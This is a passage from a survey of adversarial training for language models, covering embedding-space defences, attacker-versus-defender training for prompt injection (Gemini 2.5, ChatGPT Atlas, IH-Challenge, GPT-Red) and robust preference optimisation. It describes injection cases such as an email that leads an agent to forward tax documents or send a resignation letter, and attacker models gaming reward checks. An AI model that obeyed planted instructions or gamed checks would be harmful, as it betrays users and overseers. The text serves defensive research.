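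Here s_a(x_i) is 1 if attack a succeeds on request i, and 0 otherwise. AutoAttack scores image classifiers in the same way. The choice of measure makes a big difference. For the released CAT version of Zephyr, the average attack success rate was 20% over seven kinds of test, counting direct requests as one, but at least one of the seven succeeded on 70% of the requests.

The first figure in the table is the at-least-one success rate, where lower is better. The second is the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model answered.

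| Model | No defence | CAT | Latent adversarial training | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, 7 billion | 100% / 98.8% | 67.5% / 50.0% | 97.5% / 93.2% | 15.0% / 74.0% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 90% / 98.0% | 82.5% / 48.4% | 67.5% / 84.4% | 25.0% / 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 100% / 99.2% | 92.5% / 52.4% | 75.0% / 78.8% | 15.0% / 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 100% / 98.8% | 82.5% / 42.0% | not tested | 7.5% / 47.2% |

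Dékány and colleagues summarise this as a fall from over 50% for earlier defences to under 20% for MixAT. Neither figure holds for Llama 3, where the result is 25% for MixAT and 40% for a publicly released model with latent adversarial training, which they could not reproduce with the published code. The improvement is still large. On Zephyr, MixAT is better than CAT on both measures. On Llama 3 and the smaller Qwen model, however, it answers even fewer harmless requests than CAT, so some of its robustness there may come from refusing more often.

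The method needs both rewritten requests and disturbed embeddings. On Zephyr, training on rewritten requests alone left an at-least-one rate of 77.5%. Using the two in separate batches gave 22.5%, compared with 15% for disturbing the embeddings of the rewritten requests. The attacks also have to be updated as the model changes during training. When the researchers generated them in advance against the original model, the rate roughly doubled on both Zephyr and Llama 3. Adding some suffix attacks to the method lowered the rate to 7.5% on Zephyr and 15% on Llama 3, but training Zephyr then took 16 hours instead of about two.

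An attacker can also send the same prompt repeatedly. Dékány and colleagues sampled ten replies to each harmful prompt and found that more random sampling hardly changed the average attack success rate but raised the chance that at least one of the ten replies was harmful.

### Giving more weight to the hardest requests

All these methods average the loss over the attacked examples, so a few requests on which the model still fails badly may have little influence. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replace the average with the KL-limited worst case used against population shift. Their method, WARDEN, leaves the attack unchanged and can be added to CAT, CAPO or MixAT. The best divergence limit they found was about 0.1. If half the examples in a batch have a high loss and half a low one, this limit lets the high-loss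 half receive up to about 72% of the weight. Larger limits made the models less robust, perhaps because a handful of examples then dominated training.

WARDEN helped most where the original method had left many weaknesses. With CAPO on Mistral, it cut the average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6%, and the model still answered 95% of the 40 simple harmless requests. With CAPO on Zephyr, it cut the attack success rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests answered also fell, from 97.5% to 47.5%. The strength of the reweighting has to adapt to each batch. With one fixed setting on Mistral, the attack success rate was 53.6%, higher than without WARDEN.

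These averages cover direct requests and three kinds of attack, but not the rewriting attacks that had worked best against CAT. This is partly why the attack success rate against MixAT on Zephyr is only 1.25% here, which WARDEN reduces to zero, but 15% on the at-least-one measure. The baselines' results also depend heavily on their settings. Xhonneux and colleagues reported a suffix-attack success rate of 20% against CAPO on Mistral, while the version retrained for the WARDEN comparison had a rate of 55% and refused far fewer harmless requests. Tuning CAPO differently might therefore achieve some of WARDEN's gains.

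### Why disturbed embeddings help against real prompts

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, study a much simpler model, a one-layer linear transformer. Its prompt contains N worked examples of a linear rule, followed by a new case for which it has to predict the answer. A matrix W turns the inputs into embeddings. In training, the adversary shifts each example's embedding by up to ε. In testing, it shifts the last M examples themselves by up to ρ. Fu and Wang show that training on an upper bound of the adversarial loss gives a model whose error under the test attack is at most

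$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

The σᵢ are the singular values of W, the factors by which W stretches inputs in different directions. Training with a larger ε lowers the limit on the test error.

The intuition is that W turns a shift in an input into a shift in its embedding that is at most σ_max times as long. If σ_max is 2, a ball of radius 0.2 around the embedding covers every input shift of size 0.1. The argument is weaker for real text, since replacing a token is not a small shift. The bound is also only qualitative. Its constant term remains however large ε becomes. If σ_min were 1, a radius of 0.05 would change the denominator by less than one part in 100,000.

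The formula suggests avoiding very large or very small singular values, so Fu and Wang add a penalty on their variance to CAT. On Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model, a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older reference model 76.9% of the time before CAT, 36.7% after plain CAT and 65.1% after CAT with the penalty. Attacks succeeded somewhat more often with the penalty, and the success rate of rewriting attacks rose from 7.8% to 16.0%. On Llama 3.1, usefulness was lower with the penalty. The comparison is also not a clean test of the theory, because Fu and Wang gave the safety loss a weight of 0.5 in plain CAT and 0.1 in their own version, which could by itself make the model more useful. Changing the strength of the penalty also made little consistent difference.

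### Short attacks in training and long attacks in use

Longer suffixes are more effective attacks, but they take more memory and time to find. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, ask how long the suffixes in training need to be. They use the same kind of linear transformer, but train it against disturbed examples at the end of the prompt, not disturbed embeddings. Their bound on the error under attack grows with

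$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}$$

where M_train and M_test are the numbers of disturbed examples in training and testing. Doubling the training length therefore keeps the ratio the same against attacks four times as long. Training on 20 tokens and facing 120 gives a ratio of 0.55, the same as training on 10 and facing 30.

They then trained five real language models on suffixes of various lengths. Attacks succeeded more often when this ratio was higher, as the theory predicts. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. The result describes how the required training length grows, so 11 tokens, the square root of 120, would not necessarily be enough against 120-token attacks. It also applies only to suffixes, and training on short ones may do little against a request that somebody has rewritten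 entirely.

### Reducing over-refusal

A developer can weaken a defence after training. MixAT does not change the original weights W₀ directly but adds a small trained correction, the product of two narrow matrices A and B, so the final weights are

$$W=W_0+\lambda AB$$

with λ = 1 during training. Dékány and colleagues varied λ on Zephyr afterwards. Values between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness, while values above 1 made the model refuse too much. This is a cheap way to choose a balance, since it needs no retraining.

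Yi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, compare harmful and harmless requests to find the internal dimensions that matter most for safety, and train the model against attacks on those dimensions. While the model is in use, they also move the embeddings of requests that only look harmful closer to those of plainly harmless ones. Their method refused 26.2% of harmless requests, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier form of adversarial training they tested.

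## Language models trained against attacker models

Training against disturbed embeddings is cheap, but no user could type most of the inputs it produces. Google DeepMind and OpenAI instead use one language model, the attacker, to write attacks in ordinary text, and train another model, the defender, to withstand them. With θ for the defender's parameters, training solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_s\big[\Pr(\text{the defender fails}\mid s,a)\big],\qquad a=A(s,\theta)$$

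Here s is a task, such as summarising an email, and A(s, θ) is the attack the attacker chooses after trying candidates on the defender. If the attacker always found the most damaging text, this would be the robust objective. In practice it has a limited number of tries, so the result depends heavily on how strong and varied its attacks are.

### Prompt injection and the instruction hierarchy

Much of this work concerns agents, language models that use tools such as a browser or an email account. An agent reads text written by strangers, and an attacker can plant instructions in it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise unread emails, one of which tells the agent to forward tax documents to the attacker. This is an indirect prompt injection, whereas in a direct one the attacker is the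 person typing to the model.

A model can usually deal with a harmful request by refusing it. But He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that an agent facing an indirect injection in an email has to ignore the planted instruction and still use the rest of the email to finish the user's task. An agent that stops work whenever something looks suspicious is safe but not very useful.

The instruction hierarchy, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2024, ranks the sources of instructions. The system message from the model's provider comes first, then the developer of the application, the user, and finally the output of tools. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it as a running set of acceptable replies. Let C_i be the replies that satisfy the instructions from source i, taken in order of rank, and let B₀ contain every possible reply. Then

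$$B_i=\begin{cases}B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if some reply satisfies both}\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN, the model can still follow a user's request for a short answer. But if the user asks for the PIN, the request conflicts with the system message, so the model ignores the request.

Taken literally, this rule would not stop the attack on the tax documents, because an agent can both summarise the emails and forward the documents. To stop the attack, either a higher-ranking message must forbid actions the user did not request, or the model must treat text from tools as having no authority.

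### Human attackers in 2022

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a language model against human attackers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their system was meant to add a sentence to a short piece of fiction without injuring any characters. One model proposed sentences, and a classifier rejected those that seemed to describe an injury. Contractors looked for injuries the classifier missed, and the researchers retrained it on those examples.

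Contractors wrote the first round of attacks by hand, and GPT-3 paraphrased the successful ones for the second. In the third round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score. After all three rounds, the average time a contractor needed to find a failure had risen from 20 to 44 minutes without the tool and from 13 to 26 minutes with it.

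The original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries on ordinary test data, so the improvement was visible only under attack. The remaining failures were also less blatant. But Ziegler and colleagues had chosen the task to represent situations in which a single failure could be catastrophic, and a person with the right tool could still find a failure in under half an hour. Human attackers were also too slow to produce as many attacks as training a large model requires.

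### Gemini 2.5

By May 2025 Google DeepMind had automated the attacks. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how they built training data for Gemini 2.5:

1. They created varied conversations in which the model uses tools, with invented private data for an attacker to steal.
2. Automated attackers generated thousands of planted instructions that worked.
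3. For each successful attack, the researchers obtained a good response by adding a warning to the prompt. They kept only responses that ignored the attack and did what the user had asked.

They then fine-tuned the model on the attacked conversations and the good responses, and added some reinforcement learning. They tested the finished model by running new attack searches against it. The table gives success rates for attacks that try to steal a passport number, first for Gemini 2.0 and then for Gemini 2.5. The training data included attacks through the email tool but not through the calendar tool.

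| Attack | Email tool | Calendar tool |
|---|---|---|
| TAP, in which a language model rewrites the attack | 99.8% / 53.6% | 100% / 94.6% |
| Actor–critic, also in natural language | 66.2% / 40.8% | 96.8% / 59.6% |
| Beam search over random tokens | 74.8% / 4.2% | 98.6% / 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%. But an attacker would use whichever method works best, and with the calendar tool the best one still succeeded 94.6% of the time. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability made it easier to attack in natural language, because a model that follows instructions well may also follow planted ones.

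Testing with old attacks alone would have made the defence look much more effective. On 1,799 prompts containing attacks designed for Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Researchers have since defeated many other published defences by adapting their attacks to them.

Adding the warning to every prompt reduced TAP's success rate with the calendar tool from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, TAP's success rate against the older, less robust Gemini 2.0 was 10.8%, so in this case the warning accounted for most of the protection. The warning has a drawback that the training does not, because it is an instruction not to reveal private information even when the user wants to share it. Shi and colleagues found no noticeable loss of general ability from the training.

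### OpenAI's browser agent

In December 2025 OpenAI described a similar loop for the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser, using an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Before submitting an attack, the attacker can try it in a simulator, which returns everything the agent did and its private reasoning. This gives it an advantage over outside attackers, who never see that reasoning. In one case the attacker planted an email that made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply.

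When the attacker finds a new kind of attack, OpenAI retrains the agent, focusing on the attacks that currently succeed. It had already released one agent trained this way to all Atlas users. The announcement included no attack success rates, so outsiders could not tell how much the retraining had helped. OpenAI says prompt injection, like online fraud, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### IH-Challenge

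OpenAI published a more detailed account of such training in March 2026. Guo and colleagues built IH-Challenge, a set of tasks for teaching the instruction hierarchy, and used it to fine-tune GPT-5-Mini. Each task has a higher-priority message, an empty slot for a lower-priority one, and a short Python program that checks the reply. For example, the system message may require every reply to contain the word "kiwi", and the program looks for that word. Training then repeats four steps:

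1. The attacker reads the higher-priority message and writes a lower-priority message intended to make the defender disobey it.
2. A tool puts this message in the slot, runs the current defender and checks the reply with the program.
3. The attacker studies the result and revises its message, until it is satisfied or runs out of tries.
4. The defender answers the final message several times, and reinforcement learning makes the replies that pass the check more likely.

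The attacker is a model without safety training, and its weights never change. Its attacks still become harder to resist during training because it tests them on the defender, which keeps improving. PGD works in much the same way for images. The procedure is fixed, but it follows the current model's gradients.

Guo and colleagues deliberately keep the tasks easy. If a task involved counting, the attacker could win by making the defender count thousands of words, and training would teach counting rather than obedience to the hierarchy. They check replies with programs because a language model judge can be fooled, and the defender might learn to please the judge instead of following the rules. For the same reason, they left out jailbreaks, which no simple program can grade.

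A defender could also score well by refusing anything that mentions a password. One group of tasks therefore contains harmless requests that the attacker rewrites to look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system message describes as not confidential. Refusing these counts as a failure. The table shows average scores with and without this group.

| Training tasks | Robustness | Avoiding over-refusal | Safety | Helpfulness |
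|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 94.1% | 95.0% | 95.7% | 77.3% |
| Without the harmless requests | 95.7% | 83.1% | 97.4% | 61.3% |

Leaving out the harmless requests raised robustness by 1.6 points but lowered helpfulness by 16. A developer who compared only the robustness and safety scores would have chosen the worse model.

Across 16 benchmarks, average robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Guo and colleagues also hired 127 people to attack the models and let them refine their attacks. For most combinations of model and task type, those who succeeded shared a bounty of $510. The share of tasks on which the model withstood their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, even though they made more attempts per task against the new model (52 on average) than against the old one (33).

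The training also helped with problems it had not covered. When the researchers put a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model remained as helpful as before. This makes sense if the model had learned to prioritise the system message, since a harmful request conflicts with that policy.

Training against attackers hardly changed the model's scores on science and mathematics tests, but slightly reduced its performance in ordinary conversations. There, its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%, and a score meant to reflect users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

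Guo and colleagues then froze the improved defender and trained an attacker against it. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate climbed steadily. The defender was therefore robust against the frozen attacker it had trained against and fairly robust against people, but much less robust against an attacker that could learn.

### Training both sides at once

A developer can instead train the attacker and defender together. Whenever the defender learns to resist one method of attack, the attacker stops earning rewards for it and has to find another.

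Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, train one model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to look innocent, or a harmless request to look dangerous, and the defender responds. The defender earns rewards for safe replies, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker gets the opposite reward in each case, so it also gains by tricking the defender into refusing a harmless request. The model can reason privately in either role before it acts.

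Their theorem concerns a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Suppose that the defender's reward r is negative for an unsafe reply and zero for a plain refusal. At equilibrium the attacker uses the prompts a that are worst for the defender, whose policy is π*, so the defender's expected reward is

$$v=\min_a\ r\big(a,\pi^*(a)\big)\ \ge\ 0$$

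If v were negative, the defender could do better by refusing every prompt, which would contradict the equilibrium. So the defender replies safely even to the worst prompt.

The argument is correct, but its guarantee is weaker than it may seem. A model that refuses every request also meets the standard, so training in practice also has to reward answering harmless requests. A response counts as "safe" if the reward model scores it as safe, and nobody has shown that training a large language model reaches an equilibrium.

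The experimental results support the method better. Attackers trained against a fixed defender gradually settled on a few patterns, and training against a changing defender made their attacks 21.8% more diverse. Liu and colleagues also report that a defender trained with the method was 65.5% more robust on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak attempts, than one trained on fixed attacks.

### GPT-Red

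OpenAI applied this idea on a much larger scale in July 2026. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker, starting from GPT-5.5 and using about as much computation as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its main models. In each round, the attacker may edit one tool result or a few unprotected files. It tests ideas on the defender, then submits a final attack, and the defender resumes its work with that attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal and automatic checks don't find that it broke the rules. The defender earns one if it ignores the attack and finishes the user's task.

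Smaller experiments support training both the attacker and the defender. Defenders became more robust, and improved faster, when the attackers were also learning than when they were frozen. When only the attacker was trained, it did well against the defender it had practised on but worse against others. Even in simultaneous training, an attacker facing a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. An attacker trained against many defenders, each robust to different attacks, learned to look for the weaknesses of whichever defender it faced.

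According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the attacker succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from a public competition, compared with 13% for human attackers. Part of this lead comes from being able to test attacks on the target. GPT-5.5 without special training roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack, and did better when it could query the target.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 that month. It used GPT-Red's attacks to train the model only after GPT-Red had finished its simultaneous training with earlier models. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 failed.

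| Test of GPT-5.6 | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% |
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | 4.1% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | below 4% |
| Strong attacks, data sets and a whole domain kept out of training | from 11% to just under 50% |

The attacks that imitate the model's reasoning had succeeded about 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, so the improvement is very large. But the failure rate depends on how closely the test resembles the training, and the 0.05% figure is for the attacker whose attacks the model had trained on. The last row is probably a better guide to unfamiliar attacks, although it includes some grading errors. The tests also leave out the other safeguards that surround a released model. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary abilities and no rise in over-refusal. GPT-Red had less training on images, long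 conversations and jailbreaks, so these results are weaker evidence for those cases.

### How the game can drift from its goal

In adversarial training on images, the attacker can only change pixels within a fixed range, but an attacker model that writes text can succeed in ways unrelated to security. Training against those successes teaches the defender model the wrong behaviour.

Wallace and colleagues had to block several such shortcuts. In jailbreak tasks, an attacker could include the forbidden material in its own message and ask for a translation. This would earn a reward even though the reply gave the user no new information. In agent tasks, the attacker might edit something no real attacker could reach. Automatic filters reject both kinds of attack.

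Guo and colleagues suggest that developers may need rewards checked by programs when they scale up both attacker and defender, because otherwise the two models' goals could drift away from real robustness. Such rewards help but are not enough. In one of OpenAI's tasks, the system message banned emoji, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. A defender trained on this example could learn to avoid Chinese, which would be a form of over-refusal.

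Simultaneous training is also harder to manage. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the need to optimise several properties of both models at once.

### When more attacks give less protection

An attacker's success rate can be a poor measure of how useful its attacks are for training. Suppose one attacker breaks 70 of 100 tasks with a single trick, and another breaks 30 with three different tricks. If the defender learns to resist every trick used against it, the second attacker provides better training despite its lower success rate.

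In November 2026, He and colleagues found that training a model against the more successful of two attackers left it more vulnerable to a new attack. They used two published attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the practice tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. They retrained a separate copy of the model on each attacker's successes, then tested both copies with three attacks not used in training. The most effective of these hijacked the PISmith-trained model in 47.5% of cases and the RL-Hammer-trained model in 27.5%.

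The news report by Zorz (2026), *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, gives the numbers behind these percentages. PISmith supplied 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer 4,282. Attackers hijacked 19 of the 40 test tasks against the defence built from PISmith's attacks, and 11 against the one built from RL-Hammer's. With so few tasks, chance could account for some of the gap, but the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups the researchers tried.

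He and colleagues attribute the result partly to mode collapse. Once an attacker finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it keeps using that trick. Both attackers have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer could satisfy its diversity measure by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text. The Go programs described earlier had a related weakness, as they remained vulnerable to variants of the attacks they were trained against.

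Repetition explains why thousands of extra attacks might add nothing. It doesn't fully explain why PISmith's collection gave a worse result than RL-Hammer's, because both attackers produced repetitive attacks. The two methods may differ in other ways that matter for training.

PIPETTE, a method from He and colleagues, breaks successful attacks down into reusable components that represent different strategies. The attacker earns an extra reward when it succeeds with an attack that cannot be built from components it has already found. The defender's training assigns credit to individual tokens rather than to the whole attempt, which should make it easier for the defender to learn to ignore the attack without abandoning the task.

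Standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models trained with PIPETTE. Attackers that revised their attempts about 250 times hijacked up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks on the three models tested this way. After retraining, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86%.

### How the cost grows with model size

Larger models need more computation for each training step, but they may need either more or fewer steps to become robust. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) estimated the total computation required from public data on eight sizes of Pythia model, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The models classified messages as spam or not spam. In each round of adversarial training, a suffix search attacked 200 training examples, and the model then trained on a mixture of clean and attacked messages.

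The cost C is the computation needed, including the search for attacks, to bring the attack success rate down to 10%. For a model with N parameters, Canale found

$$C\ \propto\ N^{0.60}$$

with a 95% confidence interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much computation for its defence. The computation used for pre-training these models grows in proportion to N, so the defence's share of it falls, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. Larger models needed fewer training examples, but each one took more computation, so the total cost still rose with size. Three other classification tasks gave exponents between 0.35 and 0.49, though one of these was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

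These figures are encouraging, but they come from small classifiers, not from assistants or agents. The training procedure also changed with size: the smallest models trained for 60 rounds and the largest for only five, and the attacks strengthened more slowly for the small models. This probably inflated the computation measured for small models and made the estimated exponent too low. Among the four smallest sizes, which shared one procedure, the exponent could be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.87. The strength of the test attack was also fixed. Canale notes that the researchers who produced the data found that attackers gain more from extra computation than adversarial training does.

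The exponent also depends on the attack used in training. When the original researchers trained the models against a weaker attack, RandomToken, no model of any size reached the 10% target against the suffix search. The lowest attack success rates were between 15% and 35%, so Canale could not estimate how much computation that method would need to reach the target.

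## Preference learning with noisy or unrepresentative data

Developers teach a language model what makes a good answer by asking people to choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. Some of these choices are mistaken, and the people making them may want different things from the people who later use the model. Either problem can leave a comparison with an unusually high loss, but training should give less weight to a comparison that is mistaken and more weight to one that reflects users' preferences that are underrepresented in the data.

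### Learning from comparisons

A reward model gives a score r(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x. In the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Let y_w be the answer the annotator preferred and y_l the other. The loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

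If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the model gives that choice a probability of 88%, and the loss is 0.13. If the annotator had chosen the other answer, the loss would be 2.13. After training the reward model, the developer uses reinforcement learning to make the language model produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2023 that a developer can skip the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), derives the score from the language model's own probabilities:

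$$s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The loss has the same form as before, with this score in place of r:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to answer y for prompt x, π_ref is the original model's probability, and β controls how far the trained model drifts from the original. The two models are identical at the start, so the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving the probability of the other answer lowers the loss to 0.63.

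### Opposite weights for errors and shifts

An annotator may misread an answer or click the wrong button, and a developer wants the resulting label to count for less. The data may also be unrepresentative, for example if most annotators live in one country but many users live elsewhere, or if users send prompts on subjects that annotators rarely saw. The few comparisons that reflect the underrepresented users or prompts should then count for more.

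Suppose three comparisons have losses of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. Weights proportional to e^L put about 86% of the weight on the third comparison, while weights proportional to e^(−L) put about 4% on it. The first choice comes from a pessimistic objective, the tilted loss used against population shift. Choosing the weights q to lower the loss instead of raising it gives an optimistic objective:

$$\min_q\Big\{\sum_i q_iL_i+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q)\Big\}=-\tau\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{-L_i/\tau}\Big)$$

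In the example, with τ = 1, the pessimistic objective is 2.05 and the optimistic one is 0.87, compared with a mean of 1.33.

A developer cannot tell from the losses alone which objective to use. If 10% of annotators want short answers and the rest want long ones, the labels look the same as if everyone wanted long answers and 10% of the labels were wrong. Knowing who gave each label helps, because random mistakes are spread across annotators while a minority's preferences come from the same people.

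### Dr. DPO and mistaken labels

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, propose a version of DPO for noisy labels, Dr. DPO. It minimises

$$-\beta'\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{-L_i/\beta'}\Big)$$

where L_i is the DPO loss on comparison i. This is the optimistic objective, with β′ in place of τ. Wu and colleagues describe it as optimising against the worst case, but they maximise the log-likelihood, which is the negative of the loss, over distributions near the data. That selects the distribution on which the model already does best. In their own example, a correct comparison has a loss of 0.1 and a mislabelled one a loss of 1.0. With β′ = 0.1, almost all the weight goes to the correct one.

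The same confusion affects their theorem, which they present as an upper bound on the loss under an ideal distribution. The proof gives an upper bound on the log-likelihood, and therefore a lower bound on the loss. Dr. DPO is still a sensible response to noise, but it has no worst-case guarantee.

Wu and colleagues randomly swapped some of the labels in Anthropic's collection of about 170,000 conversations, then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the data. In the table, accuracy is how often the model ranks the two answers to a test prompt as the annotator did. The win rate is how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to the one the annotator chose.

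| Labels swapped | DPO accuracy | Dr. DPO accuracy | DPO win rate | Dr. DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 66.2% | 54.4% | 56.7% |
| 40% | 55.2% | 58.8% | 49.0% | 61.7% |

The accuracy gains are modest but consistent across noise levels. The win rates are harder to interpret, because Dr. DPO's win rate is higher with 40% of the labels swapped than with none swapped, even though its accuracy is seven points lower. Wu and colleagues attribute the gain on unaltered data to mistakes already in it. That may be right, but ignoring a dissenting minority could also raise accuracy on test labels from the same pool of annotators.

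Randomly swapped preference labels are probably the easiest kind of noise to handle. If annotators instead consistently prefer confident but wrong answers, the model learns this preference and its loss on those comparisons falls, so optimistic weighting makes them count for more.

### Robust DPO under shift

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) uses the pessimistic objective. Its KLDPO method weights each comparison in proportion to e^(L/τ), the reverse of Dr. DPO's weighting. A second method, WDPO, lets the adversary move the data within a Wasserstein ball. In practice, it penalises the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the data.

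In one experiment, GPT-2 was trained on preferences that favoured text expressing fear, then tested as the preferences shifted towards anger. DPO did best when the test preferences were close to those in training, but its performance dropped sharply as they moved away, while both robust methods stayed fairly steady.

They also trained Llama models on comparisons labelled by a reward model and ran standard ability tests. On the 8-billion-parameter model, KLDPO with τ = 0.01 scored 0.75 for following instructions, against 0.62 for DPO, and 0.22 against 0.03 for mathematics. It scored lower than DPO on multi-step reasoning, 0.36 against 0.44. These tests provide little evidence about how KLDPO performs for users with different preferences. The comparison also leaves out the model's scores before preference training, so KLDPO may have avoided damage that DPO caused rather than improved the model's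 mathematics.

A τ of 0.01 puts very heavy weight on the hardest comparisons. A comparison whose loss is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 150 times the weight. This was less dangerous here than it would be with human labels, because each comparison was between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten answers, so few can have been labelled the wrong way round.

Worst-case training may also need more data. For a simplified class of models, Xu and colleagues prove that with n training examples, the error in WDPO's and KLDPO's parameters shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for DPO. At those rates, halving the error takes 16 times as much data for WDPO and KLDPO, but only four times as much for DPO. Xu and colleagues do not know whether the slower rate is unavoidable.

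*TPO* (October 2026) combines changes in labels, prompts and the mix of groups in one objective. Its treatment of labels shows that pessimism can sometimes help with noise. Suppose an adversary may flip each label with a probability of up to 10%. The worst-case loss is then lowest when the model gives the preferred answer a 90% chance, a reward gap of 2.2. Ordinary DPO would keep widening the gap. An adversary that alters labels within each comparison therefore discourages overconfidence, whereas one that reweights whole comparisons can magnify labelling mistakes.

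### Protecting groups of annotators

If the developer knows which group each annotator belongs to, the adversary can reweight groups instead of single comparisons. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the idea of Group DRO to DPO:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}L_{\mathrm{DPO},i}(\theta)$$

where n_g is the number of comparisons from group g. They tested a variant with a squared loss on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. It lowered the loss of the worst-off country and narrowed the gap between countries. In simulations, weighting groups by size made no difference when they were equally large but had different preferences, and the robust method still helped. By their own account, it brings little benefit when groups are balanced and equally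 hard to learn.

Ramesh and colleagues include the user's group in the prompt, so the model can give Egyptian and Japanese users different answers, though it still has to learn every group's preferences with the same limited capacity.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, address the harder case, where one model must serve everyone without information about which group a user belongs to. A single reward model learns the average of the groups' preferences, and they prove a lower bound on how badly this serves a group. The bound rises as the group becomes smaller or its preferences more distinctive. In a test with equal numbers of users from two groups, a single reward model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72% for that group and 42% for the smaller one, which is worse than guessing.

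Their method first learns a reward model for each group, without needing group labels:

1. Assign each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's choices.
2. Retrain each reward model on the users assigned to it.
3. Repeat until the assignments settle.

Reinforcement learning then repeatedly improves the language model for whichever group currently has the lowest expected reward. The table shows how often GPT-4, playing a member of each group, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

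| Training | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward model, ten times as many from A | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |

The fairest comparison is with the single reward model trained on equal groups, because MaxMin-RLHF also seems to have been trained on an even split. MaxMin-RLHF leads that model by eight points for group B. With only 50 test prompts, this is a difference of about four answers, though the results on two other pairs of groups also favour MaxMin-RLHF. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, so their preferences may have been more consistent than those of real people.

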